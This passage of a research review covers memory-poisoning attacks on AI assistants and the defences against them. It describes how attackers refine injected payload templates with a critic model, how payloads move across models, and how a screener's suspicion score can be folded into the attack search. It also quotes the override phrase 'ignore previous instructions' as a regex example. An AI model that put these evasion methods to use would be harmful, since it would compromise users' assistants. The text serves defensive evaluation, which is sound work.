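Stored memories often affected later conversations. For five of the models, the researchers followed each attack from the document to the later session, using a separate model to select relevant memories. When the later request was related to the false memory, 41.0% to 73.9% of behaviour attacks and 3.0% to 66.0% of action attacks succeeded from start to finish. When the request was unrelated, at most 1% of behaviour attacks and 5% of action attacks succeeded.

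### How the attacker revises a payload

The search for a template uses two language models. Kimi-K2.5 writes a candidate template, and the program inserts it into three documents. GLM-4.7-Flash, a small model standing in for the victim's assistant, then processes the documents. Kimi-K2.5 also acts as a critic, reviewing the attempts and explaining the failures, for example that the assistant ignored the text, treated it as untrusted or saved something with a different meaning. Kimi-K2.5 then uses these comments to revise the template, for up to ten rounds per batch of documents.

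After repeating this process about 200 times, the researchers had 30 templates that worked on the stand-in. They tried these on Claude Haiku 4.5, kept the best ten, tried those on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and chose one. None of the six models in the table was used to develop or choose the template, so an attacker can evidently prepare a template on one model and use it on others. The practice documents involved only behaviour goals, which may partly explain why the template worked less well for actions.

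For the adaptive version, the researchers repeated the search with the defence switched on in the stand-in, so the critic could comment on failures the defence caused. This attacker knows the format of the defended prompt and can test against it as often as they like, but gets no feedback from the victim's model.

### Telling the assistant not to store

Pulipaka and colleagues used the standard and adaptive templates against four defences that change the assistant's prompt. These defences are prevention rather than screening, because the assistant receives instructions about what not to save but no separate check examines the candidate entry.

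The simplest defence is a short list of rules, such as not updating memory from a document unless the user confirms the information. The second, optimised prompt hardening, improves such rules with a program called GEPA, which tests a set of rules, passes the failures to a language model and has it write a better set. The third, spotlighting, marks where an untrusted document begins and ends and adds a reminder after it. The fourth combines spotlighting with the simple rules.

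The table shows storage rates for behaviour goals with tool-based memory.

| Model | Optimised rules, standard attack | Optimised rules, adaptive attack | Spotlighting, standard attack | Spotlighting, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.2% | 15.2% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 2.6% | 69.6% | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.4% | 25.2% | 78.8% | 67.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 6.2% | 64.6% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
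| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The optimised rules seemed to work on every model until attackers adapted to them. Storage of poisoned memories then rose tenfold on Kimi-K2.6. For DeepSeek, the paper gives the storage rate under the adaptive attack as 21.8% in one sentence but 25.2% in two tables. One of the tables includes a confidence interval, so 25.2% is probably correct.

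How the researchers developed the rules helps explain the rise. They first tuned the rules against an early version of the attack, and the rules handled about 22 of 24 validation cases correctly. When the researchers switched to the standard attack, the same rules handled only 6 of 24. They then retuned the rules against the standard attack and reached 24 of 24. The low rates in the table's first column therefore come from the attack that the rules were designed to stop.

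It is unclear whether the adaptive attack was developed against the optimised rules. The paper lists only one adaptive template, which it describes as tuned for documents with spotlighting markers. If the attack wasn't developed against the rules, a template aimed directly at them might work even better.

Zero successes in 500 attempts puts the true success rate for a given template below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. That is a good result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it applies only to the two templates the researchers tried, neither of which was developed using feedback from these models.

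The adaptive template was sometimes worse than the standard one, as on DeepSeek with spotlighting. A real attacker would use whichever worked better, so the higher of the two success rates is the fairer measure of a defence. Even the higher rate can underestimate how often an attacker could succeed. In a separate test of spotlighting on Kimi-K2.6, an adaptive payload succeeded in 3% of behaviour cases when placed at the end of the document and in 61% when placed about a quarter of the way through.

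An assistant that followed the optimised rules perfectly would also fail to save genuine announcements, because the rules allow it to save something only when the user asks for it in their own message.

### The document scanner

The study also includes two screeners, which examine a document for signs of an attack. One is a document scanner, a language model that reads each document before the assistant does. It reports whether the document contains injected instructions and, if so, the words they begin and end with, so the system can cut out that passage and keep the rest.

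Pulipaka and colleagues tested five open models as scanners on 900 documents, 200 of them in languages other than English. They inserted one of 20 fixed payloads at a random point in each document. Ten of the payloads were designed to plant memories, for instance from inside a web page's comments, and the other ten were well-known prompt injections.

| Scanner | True positive rate | Passage located |
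|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 99.9–100% | 95.5–98.5% |
| Qwen-3.6-35B | 97.9–99.8% | 92.1–96.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.8–97.0% | 63.8–74.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 82.8–88.0% | 47.8–60.0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 67.5–85.5% | 34.2–47.0% |

Each range covers three groups of documents: those for behaviour goals, those for actions and those in other languages. The paper's headline figure for locating the passage, above 0.96, matches the average of Gemma-4-26B's three results. The test counts a passage as located if the reported opening and closing words each have a similarity above 0.5 to the real ones, so a scanner could pass and still leave a few words of the payload behind. The researchers don't report how often an assistant stored the false memory after the reported passage was removed.

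All five scanners had a false positive rate of zero. If the harmless test documents were the same 900 without a payload, the true rate is probably below about 0.3% for documents of that kind. But ordinary articles and court decisions are easy cases. A harder test would include documents that legitimately give instructions to an AI system, such as a coding project's notes for AI assistants.

The scanner was not tested against the optimised attacks. The paper's main text presents the standard and adaptive templates as a stress test for all its defences, but the appendix shows that the scanner's results come only from the 20 fixed payloads. The scanner's high scores are evidence that a capable model can find undisguised instructions in a long document, but not that it can resist an attacker who knows about the scanner.

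Such an attacker could run the same search with the scanner in place of the assistant's rules. Anyone can download Gemma-4-26B, and its output would be unusually helpful to the critic because it identifies the words that exposed the payload.

### Activation probes

The other screener, an activation probe, uses the assistant's own model. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The probe is a small classifier trained to recognise an attack from these numbers. It adds little computation, but it needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model through a public interface normally can't use one.

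Pulipaka and colleagues trained probes on six open models, using 125 harmless examples and 250 poisoned ones. Each model's best single-layer probe had an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.99. An AUROC of 1 would mean that every poisoned document scored higher than every harmless one.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a usable threshold exists. Suppose 5% of harmless documents score higher than every poisoned document, and the other 95% score lower than every poisoned one. The AUROC is 0.95, but any threshold that catches an attack also flags at least 5% of harmless documents. If the system can tolerate a false positive rate of only 1%, this probe catches no attacks. A different probe with the same AUROC might catch 95% of attacks with no false positives. The paper gives no false positive rate for the probes, so their practical value is unknown.

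The probes may also have learned to detect something other than the attack. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports that such probes can pass standard tests by tracking how far a conversation has progressed and how much text the agent has just read. Pulipaka and colleagues checked for one such shortcut and found that probes trained on payloads at the end of a document did almost as well on payloads in random positions. But if the harmless documents contained no instructions to the assistant, a probe that reacted to any such instruction would have scored just as well.

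The researchers report no adaptive test of the probes either, so an AUROC of 0.99 doesn't show that the probes would withstand an adaptive attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested prompt-injection detectors more broadly and got past three of them in more than 90% of attacks and past PIGuard in 71%. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), an optimised string of text cut a probe's true positive rate from 100% to 47.5%, although the probe had an AUROC of 0.993.

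### What a sound adaptive test needs

Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, because a design is hard to keep secret for long. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who have full access to a model's internals, those who receive its scores, and those who see only its final output. When they tested detectors, they gave the attacker both the verdict and the confidence score.

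An attacker who sends an email can't see whether the recipient's assistant stored anything, but they can often open an account with the same assistant, give it the same email and look at its memory. A test that gives the attacker no feedback is therefore too lenient for most commercial products.

*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of this easier kind. The researchers prepared their payloads on undefended systems and used them unchanged against eight defences, including a GPT-5.4 detector for memory manipulation. The attack remained substantially effective against the filters. A filter that fails this test is weak, but a filter that passes could still fail against an attacker who knows about it.

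Once the attacker has the screener's score, they can include it in the search. If $L(p)$ is low when payload $p$ achieves the attacker's goal and $s(p)$ is the suspicion score, the attacker looks for

$$\min_p \; L(p) + \lambda\, s(p),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much evasion counts. *BASIS* (2026) tests its own probe this way. Some properties are harder to optimise than wording. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) observes that the defences that survive adaptive attacks tend to rely on things an attacker can't cheaply change, such as the record of where a text came from. A fair test lets the attacker rewrite an email about Anna's address but not the system's record of who sent it, unless the attacker could take over a colleague's account.

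An attack that fails after ten attempts might succeed after a thousand, so a study needs to report how many attempts the attacker had. GCG, which searches for effective strings of tokens, normally makes 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 in total. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence isn't secure if an attacker can break it in a day on an ordinary cluster of processors.

For memory attacks, it would help to count an attacker's private practice attempts separately from messages sent to the victim. Practice takes little effort and goes unnoticed, whereas each message to the victim could raise an alarm. Even a large budget for automated attacks doesn't replace human attackers. On a selected set of tasks, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants in a competition with more than 500 entrants collectively succeeded in all of them.

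The tester should fix the false positive rate by setting the threshold on harmless entries before the attack begins and not changing it afterwards. Otherwise a screener can appear to resist adaptation just by flagging more of everything. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* did this when testing its probe, holding the false positive rate at 5% for both the ordinary and the optimised attack.

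The harmless entries need to include some that resemble attacks, such as genuine changes of address. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) found that harmless prompts that look malicious raised existing detectors' false positive rates, and that adaptive attacks drove the detectors' true positive rates close to zero. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* recommends counting how many otherwise successful attacks a monitor stops at a fixed false positive rate. This excludes attacks that would have failed anyway, because catching them can make a screener look more effective than it is.

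**Success counted through to behaviour.** A payload that evades the screener may no longer do anything. Adding a screener to Pulipaka and colleagues' formula for the whole attack gives

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\, s_i\, r_i\, b_i,$$

where each term is 1 or 0. For attack $i$, $a_i$ is 1 if the screener admits the payload, $s_i$ if the system stores the false memory, $r_i$ if it later retrieves the memory, and $b_i$ if the assistant then acts as the attacker intended. One failure at any stage makes the whole product zero.

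Rewording a payload to evade a screener can make the AI system less likely to store it. When Pulipaka and colleagues tested different wordings without defences, GPT-5.4 stored the false memory in 97.5% of cases when the payload openly asked it to save something, but in only 8.3% when the payload just mentioned the fact in passing. Suppose a screener catches 99% of open requests and none of the passing mentions. An attacker who switches from open requests to passing mentions raises the storage rate only from about 1% to 8%, even though the screener misses every passing mention. The memory systems in the GhostWriter study offer less protection of this kind, since they stored almost every payload, including the descriptive ones.

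The search also needs a fixed goal, or the attacker may drift towards harmless entries that are easy to store. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) defines success before the search starts and restores the test environment before every attempt. Restoring the environment is especially important when testing memory, since an entry left over from a failed attempt could help a later one succeed.

Pulipaka and colleagues report end-to-end success rates only for undefended assistants, but their figures allow a rough estimate for Kimi-K2.6 with the optimised rules. Without a defence, the system retrieved 94.9% of stored behaviour memories when the later request was related, and 73.4% of those retrieved changed the answer. If the same percentages applied to memories that got past the rules, about 4% of standard attacks and 45% of adaptive ones would change the assistant's behaviour.

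## What screening costs when nobody is attacking

Attackers write few, if any, of the entries that an ordinary user's assistant proposes to store, but a screener has to check them all. Studies usually report how many attacks a defence stops, but seldom how it affects everything else. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested four defences on harmless conversations alone.

### Four defences and no attacks

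Bhowmik used the memory system Mem0 to extract memories from the first 150 turns of each of five LoCoMo conversations. An agent then answered 255 questions, using the ten stored memories most similar to each one. The conversations contained the answers to 200 of these questions. The other 55 couldn't be answered from the conversations, so the right response was to decline. Bhowmik ran each set-up three times. One model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, extracted the memories, answered the questions and acted as the judge in two of the defences.

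- The pattern filter blocks a turn that matches any of eight regular expressions, which are search patterns for text, here for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions".
- The source check blocks turns that didn't come from the user.
- The write-time judge reads each turn with the speaker's name and labels it suspicious or benign.
- The retrieval-time judge reads each retrieved memory alone, without the question or the original turn, and keeps or drops it.

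The table combines the three runs. Accuracy refers to the 200 questions with answers.

| Defence | Harmless items blocked | Extra tokens | Change in accuracy, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern filter | 0 of 2,250 turns | 0% | +0.7 (includes zero) |
| Source check | 0 of 2,250 turns | 0% | +0.8 (includes zero) |
| Write-time judge | 9 of 2,250 turns (0.4%) | 1.5% | +4.7 (+0.4 to +9.1) |
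| Retrieval-time judge | 169 of 7,650 memories (2.2%) | 3.0% | +0.6 (−2.6 to +3.8) |
| All four | 0.4% of turns, 1.3% of memories | 4.5% | +4.7 (+0.1 to +9.4) |

No defence caused a detectable loss of accuracy. But the intervals extend 2.4 to 4.6 points on either side of the estimates, so a loss of one or two points could have gone unnoticed.

The gains of 4.7 points are probably not a benefit of screening. Blocking one turn changes what Mem0 extracts from later turns, so the defended and undefended agents answered from different memories. Accuracy on one conversation rose by 9.1 points with the source check on, even though the check blocked nothing.

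The write-time judge blocked the same three turns in every run, so the evidence is three false alarms in 750 turns. If the turns were independent, the true rate could be from about 0.1% to 1.2%.

The retrieval-time judge dropped only 2.2% of the memories it examined, but the system retrieves ten memories for each question, and 14.9% of questions lost at least one. The judge also examines a memory again each time the system retrieves it, and it dropped each flagged memory an average of 2.4 times.

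An annotator who didn't know how the agent had answered then examined 50 of the dropped memories. The memory's content justified only two of the drops, and both were among four cases that the annotator found unclear and Bhowmik decided. Of the 48 unjustified drops, 26 removed a memory relevant to the question. In three of those 26 cases, the undefended agent answered correctly and the defended one did not. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much useful information a filter withholds.

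The retrieval-time judge may have done worse because it had only a short extracted memory, while the write-time judge had the whole turn. The two judges also had different prompts, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. Bhowmik suggests giving the retrieval-time judge the question and the original turn, which would use more tokens, but did not test this.

### A loss that came mostly from a different model

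An earlier version of the study reported that the retrieval-time judge lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. In that version, GPT-4o-mini judged the memories and answered the questions when the defense was on, but Gemini answered the questions when it was off. No call failed, and the results looked plausible.

Bhowmik ran GPT-4o-mini without a defence to separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of adding the judge. Accuracy was 2.9 points lower than with Gemini, and turning the judge on lowered it by another 1.5 points. The change of model therefore accounted for about two thirds of the reported loss, although neither drop was large enough on its own to rule out chance.

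### What friendly conversations leave out

LoCoMo's speakers chat about their lives, give few standing instructions and don't paste in web pages, emails or company policies, so the defences rarely had to handle harmless text that resembles an attack. The source check could not raise a false alarm, because LoCoMo doesn't record where a turn came from and Bhowmik's program treated every turn as the user's. In an office assistant, the same rule would block every fact that arrives by email, including Anna's genuine change of address.

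Detectors can do much more damage on other tasks. Bhowmik cites a result from AgentDojo, the set of prompt-injection tests, in which a detector's false alarms cut GPT-4o's completion rate on harmless tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%.

The token figures also depend on the system. Mem0 already calls a model for every turn, so one more short call adds little. The same check would increase token use by a larger percentage in a system that stores raw text without calling a model. The retrieval-time judge makes ten calls per question, so its token use grows with the number of questions.

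Regular expressions work best on text with a fixed form. A pattern such as `ignore (all )?previous instructions` matches the phrase with or without "all", but misses "disregard what you were told earlier". It would also block a user's security course notes if they quoted the phrase. Passwords and access keys are easier to describe with a pattern. NVIDIA's *What prevents an AI coding agent from writing API keys it sees* describes a filter that checks memory files for 14 kinds of secret before the agent can save the files.

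Even detectors that look for secrets such as passwords sometimes reject harmless text. Aegis, the memory system in *Utility Under Attack*, refused to store 109 of 124,462 harmless exchanges (0.09%) because they discussed software settings and contained strings that looked like passwords. None of these exchanges came from a session needed to answer a test question, so the refusals did not affect the score.

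A classifier that learns suspicious words from examples can still treat ordinary words as signs of an attack. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, lists the words that a simple classifier weighted most heavily as signs of an attack. "Tool" and "internal" had higher weights than "disregard", and the weight for "guidelines" was only slightly lower. An email about a company's internal guidelines would therefore start with a high suspicion score.

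### When a useful memory goes missing

The harm from a lost memory depends on what it contained. Forgetting a favourite film is a nuisance and forgetting a peanut allergy could be dangerous, but an accuracy score counts each as one wrong answer.

*Utility Under Attack* tests Aegis, a system that ranks memories partly by how much it trusts their source, when the useful information comes from a distrusted source. The test gave the lowest trust level to the memories containing the answers to 120 questions and planted nothing false. With source weighting off, the assistant answered 85.8% of the questions correctly. With a weight high enough to reduce the effect of planted memories, it answered 4.2% correctly, because none of the memories with the answers ranked high enough to be retrieved. It declined to answer in 96.2% of cases instead of inventing something. Source weighting excluded these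 memories only at retrieval, but a write-time rule that rejected everything from outside would lose the same information permanently.

A screener can also damage entries already in the store. *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* (2026) tested a write-time gate that decides whether to admit a claim and whether that claim should replace an older one. Over 122 attacked test items, the gate rejected three claims and invalidated 123, including true ones. The answers' F1 score fell by 0.075, and the number of successful attacks rose from seven to nine. In a separate test, the gate added only 2.7% to response time, so a latency measurement would not have revealed the damage.

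### False alarms for each attack caught

Suppose a share $\pi$ of candidate entries are attacks. The number of false alarms for each attack caught is

$$\frac{\mathrm{FPR}\,(1-\pi)}{\mathrm{TPR}\;\pi},$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The table uses PromptArmor's rates from Dash and colleagues, 67.67% and 1.00%.

| Attacks among candidate entries | False alarms per attack caught |
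|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 15 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 148 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,478 |

More than half the cases in Dash and colleagues' benchmark are attacks, so its results don't indicate these numbers. PromptArmor's false positive rate is uncertain because the test was probably small, so the figure for one attack in 10,000 could be anywhere from about 30 to 430.

Other detectors show the same pattern. *PIDS-Bench* calculates that 89% of alarms from its best fine-tuned detector would be real when one text in ten is an attack, 43% when one in 100 is, and 7% when one in 1,000 is.

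The false alarm rate also depends on the kind of harmless text being screened. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. When attacks made up 2% of cases and the threshold was set to catch 80% of them, the detector raised 12.2 false alarms for each attack it caught. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of harmless runs that resembled attacks. A screener for an office assistant that handles many address changes and payment instructions would probably have a similar problem.

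In *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, Leong (2026) withdrew a recommendation for a detector because it raised too many false alarms. The detector looked for an agent that reads its memory and then sends a message, which an attack may require but ordinary work also involves. In tests with 13 models, its false positive rate was between 24.7% and 57.6%. If 1% of cases were attacks, at most 3.85% of its alarms would be real, or at least about 25 false alarms for each attack caught. Checking for unfamiliar recipients didn't solve the problem, because that check flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside business contacts.

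The next table applies PromptArmor's rates to different volumes of entries, assuming one attack in 10,000 and one minute to review each alarm.

| Candidate entries a day | False alarms a day | Attacks caught | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | One in about ten months | 30 seconds |
| 1,000 | 10 | One in 15 days | 10 minutes |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 7 a day | 17 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 68 a day | 168 hours |

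The first row might describe one busy user. Reviewing an entry every other day is little work, but the user would see about 148 harmless entries for each attack and might start approving them without reading them. The workload in the last row would take 21 people working eight hours a day. They would read other people's private memories, and they would have to contact Anna to find out whether she had moved, which takes longer than a minute.

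If a screener rejects entries outright and raises 148 false alarms per caught attack, it is worthwhile only when an average attack does more than 148 times as much harm as losing an average harmless entry. If only half of stored attacks would have changed the assistant's behaviour, those that do must be about 300 times as harmful as losing a harmless entry. A redirected contract could easily do that much harm, but a planted preference for a brand of coffee might not. This is a reason to set stricter thresholds for entries that could redirect messages or money than for ordinary preferences.

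### How long the checks take

Published timings range from under a millisecond to several seconds. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) provides a baseline by timing a write to a local memory store without a language-model judge. *Send a SCOUT First* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared rules, small classifiers and language-model judges. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) passes a text's embedding to a small classifier, and *Gate AI* (2026) combines several classifiers with a slower analysis that it can defer. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) uses a small language model that writes about 36 words of reasoning before its decision. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) timed general-purpose models as judges.

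| Step | Time for one text | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an entry, no judge | 4.3 ms median | *SuperLocalMemory* |
| Keyword and pattern rules | Well under 1 ms | Zhang and colleagues |
| Embedding and small classifier | 41 ms median, 326 ms at the 99th percentile | *Reflex-Guard* |
| Several classifiers, then slower analysis | 53 ms median, 571 ms at the 95th percentile | *Gate AI* |
| Small language model as judge | 404 ms median, or 293 ms with faster serving software | *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* |
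| General-purpose model as judge | 1.5 to 5.9 seconds | *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* |

The studies used different hardware and texts, so only large differences between their results mean much. Slower judges didn't always score higher. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, the fastest judge had an F1 score of 0.844, the best scored 0.871 in about four seconds, and the slowest scored 0.863.

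Delay matters less if nobody is waiting for the write. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, lists storing memories after the assistant has replied as a common way to hide the delay. Waiting until then also lets the system check entries in batches. The small judge in the table took only 37 ms per text when it processed 32 at a time, although each text still has to wait for its batch. New entries are missing from memory until they are checked and stored. This rarely matters within the same conversation, because the assistant still has the original messages in its context, but another agent or a conversation opened seconds later wouldn't have them.

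### Block, hold or check in stages

Blocking a flagged entry before the write keeps it out completely, so a false alarm loses the entry unless the system keeps a copy. NVIDIA's filter returns an error that lists the matched patterns for the agent. Vectorize's product documentation describes a memory service that leaves out the blocked item, stores the rest of the batch and records the event in a security log. It returns an error only if it blocks every item. An assistant built on such a service could therefore tell a user it will remember an allergy and get no error when the service blocks that entry.

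The system also needs a rule for when the judge is unavailable. Bhowmik's earlier code admitted an entry if the call to the judge still failed after several attempts, so an outage would have silently disabled the defence. Storing nothing until the judge is available again is safer against attacks, but it delays every new memory.

Quarantine makes false alarms reversible. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, advises developers to block and log clearly harmful memory inputs and send ambiguous ones to a queue for human review. The queue will tend to hold entries that resemble attacks, such as new addresses, changes to payment details, standing instructions from colleagues and login procedures. Users may need some of them the same day. While Anna's genuine new address waits for approval, the assistant will keep using the old one unless it is notified that a change is pending.

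A system can reduce this risk by holding back actions as well as entries. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a memory shared by several agents. A new entry starts as tentative, and by default other agents can't read it until it has passed checks on its evidence, sources, dates and conflicts with other entries. Entries that fail go into quarantine with a reason. If two equally authoritative sources disagree, the user decides. While any entries are still tentative, the system blocks irreversible actions, such as sending an email or a refund, but allows reversible ones.

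In tests with five models, MemTX responded about as quickly as eight other methods but used up to 14% more tokens. All nine methods allowed between 91.1% and 97.8% of legitimate actions. A stricter version of MemTX also required at least one fully approved entry before any irreversible action. It lowered task success by up to nine percentage points on the main tests when the memory started without approved entries, but had no detectable effect when the memory already held some. New users would therefore see most of the drop in task success.

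Returning an error can also weaken a check. In some of the harder tests, MemTX correctly rejected an outdated entry, but the agent tried again in a new transaction, and the check then failed to detect that the entry was outdated.

A fast filter can reduce the number of calls to a slow judge. Suppose a filter flags 80% of attacks and 5% of harmless entries, and a judge then confirms 85% of the flagged attacks and 10% of the flagged harmless entries. Together they catch 68% of attacks with a false positive rate of 0.5%. At one attack in 10,000 entries, that is about 74 false alarms per attack caught, half as many as with PromptArmor. The judge needs about 500 calls per 10,000 entries instead of 10,000, which reduces total judging time from over four hours to about 13 minutes at 1.5 seconds per call. The real gain could be smaller, because the judge may make the same errors on harmless text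 as the filter.

In this arrangement, the judge never examines attacks that the filter misses, such as a plainly worded false address. Aegis also uses an entry's source to decide when to call its optional model-based classifier. It calls the classifier when an entry comes from an untrusted or unknown source, will go into shared memory, or was flagged but not blocked by the pattern rules. For example, Aegis calls the classifier for an address taken from an email but can skip it for a user's remark about a favourite film.

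Zhang and colleagues' system, SCOUT, chooses the checks separately for each text. A small language model predicts which cheap detectors will be right, based on their performance on similar texts. SCOUT runs those detectors. It calls GPT-4o only if their results disagree too much and the small model predicts that GPT-4o will be right, or if the small model predicts that none of the cheap detectors will be right. These are the results on 450 texts.

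| Screener | Attacks missed | Harmless texts flagged | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | 65.1% | 26.7% | 0.1 seconds |
| DeBERTa, a small classifier | 23.1% | 32.8% | 9 seconds |
| GPT-4o on every text | 11.8% | 2.1% | 656 seconds |
| SCOUT | 6.3% | 7.2% | 395 seconds |

SCOUT missed about half as many attacks as GPT-4o alone and took 40% less time, but it flagged more than three times as many harmless texts. That tradeoff may be worthwhile on this test set, where 57% of the texts are attacks. If only one text in 10,000 were an attack, the same rates would produce about 770 false alarms per attack caught for SCOUT and 240 for GPT-4o alone. Both figures would probably be lower for everyday memories, because many of the harmless texts in the test contain instructions that resemble attacks.
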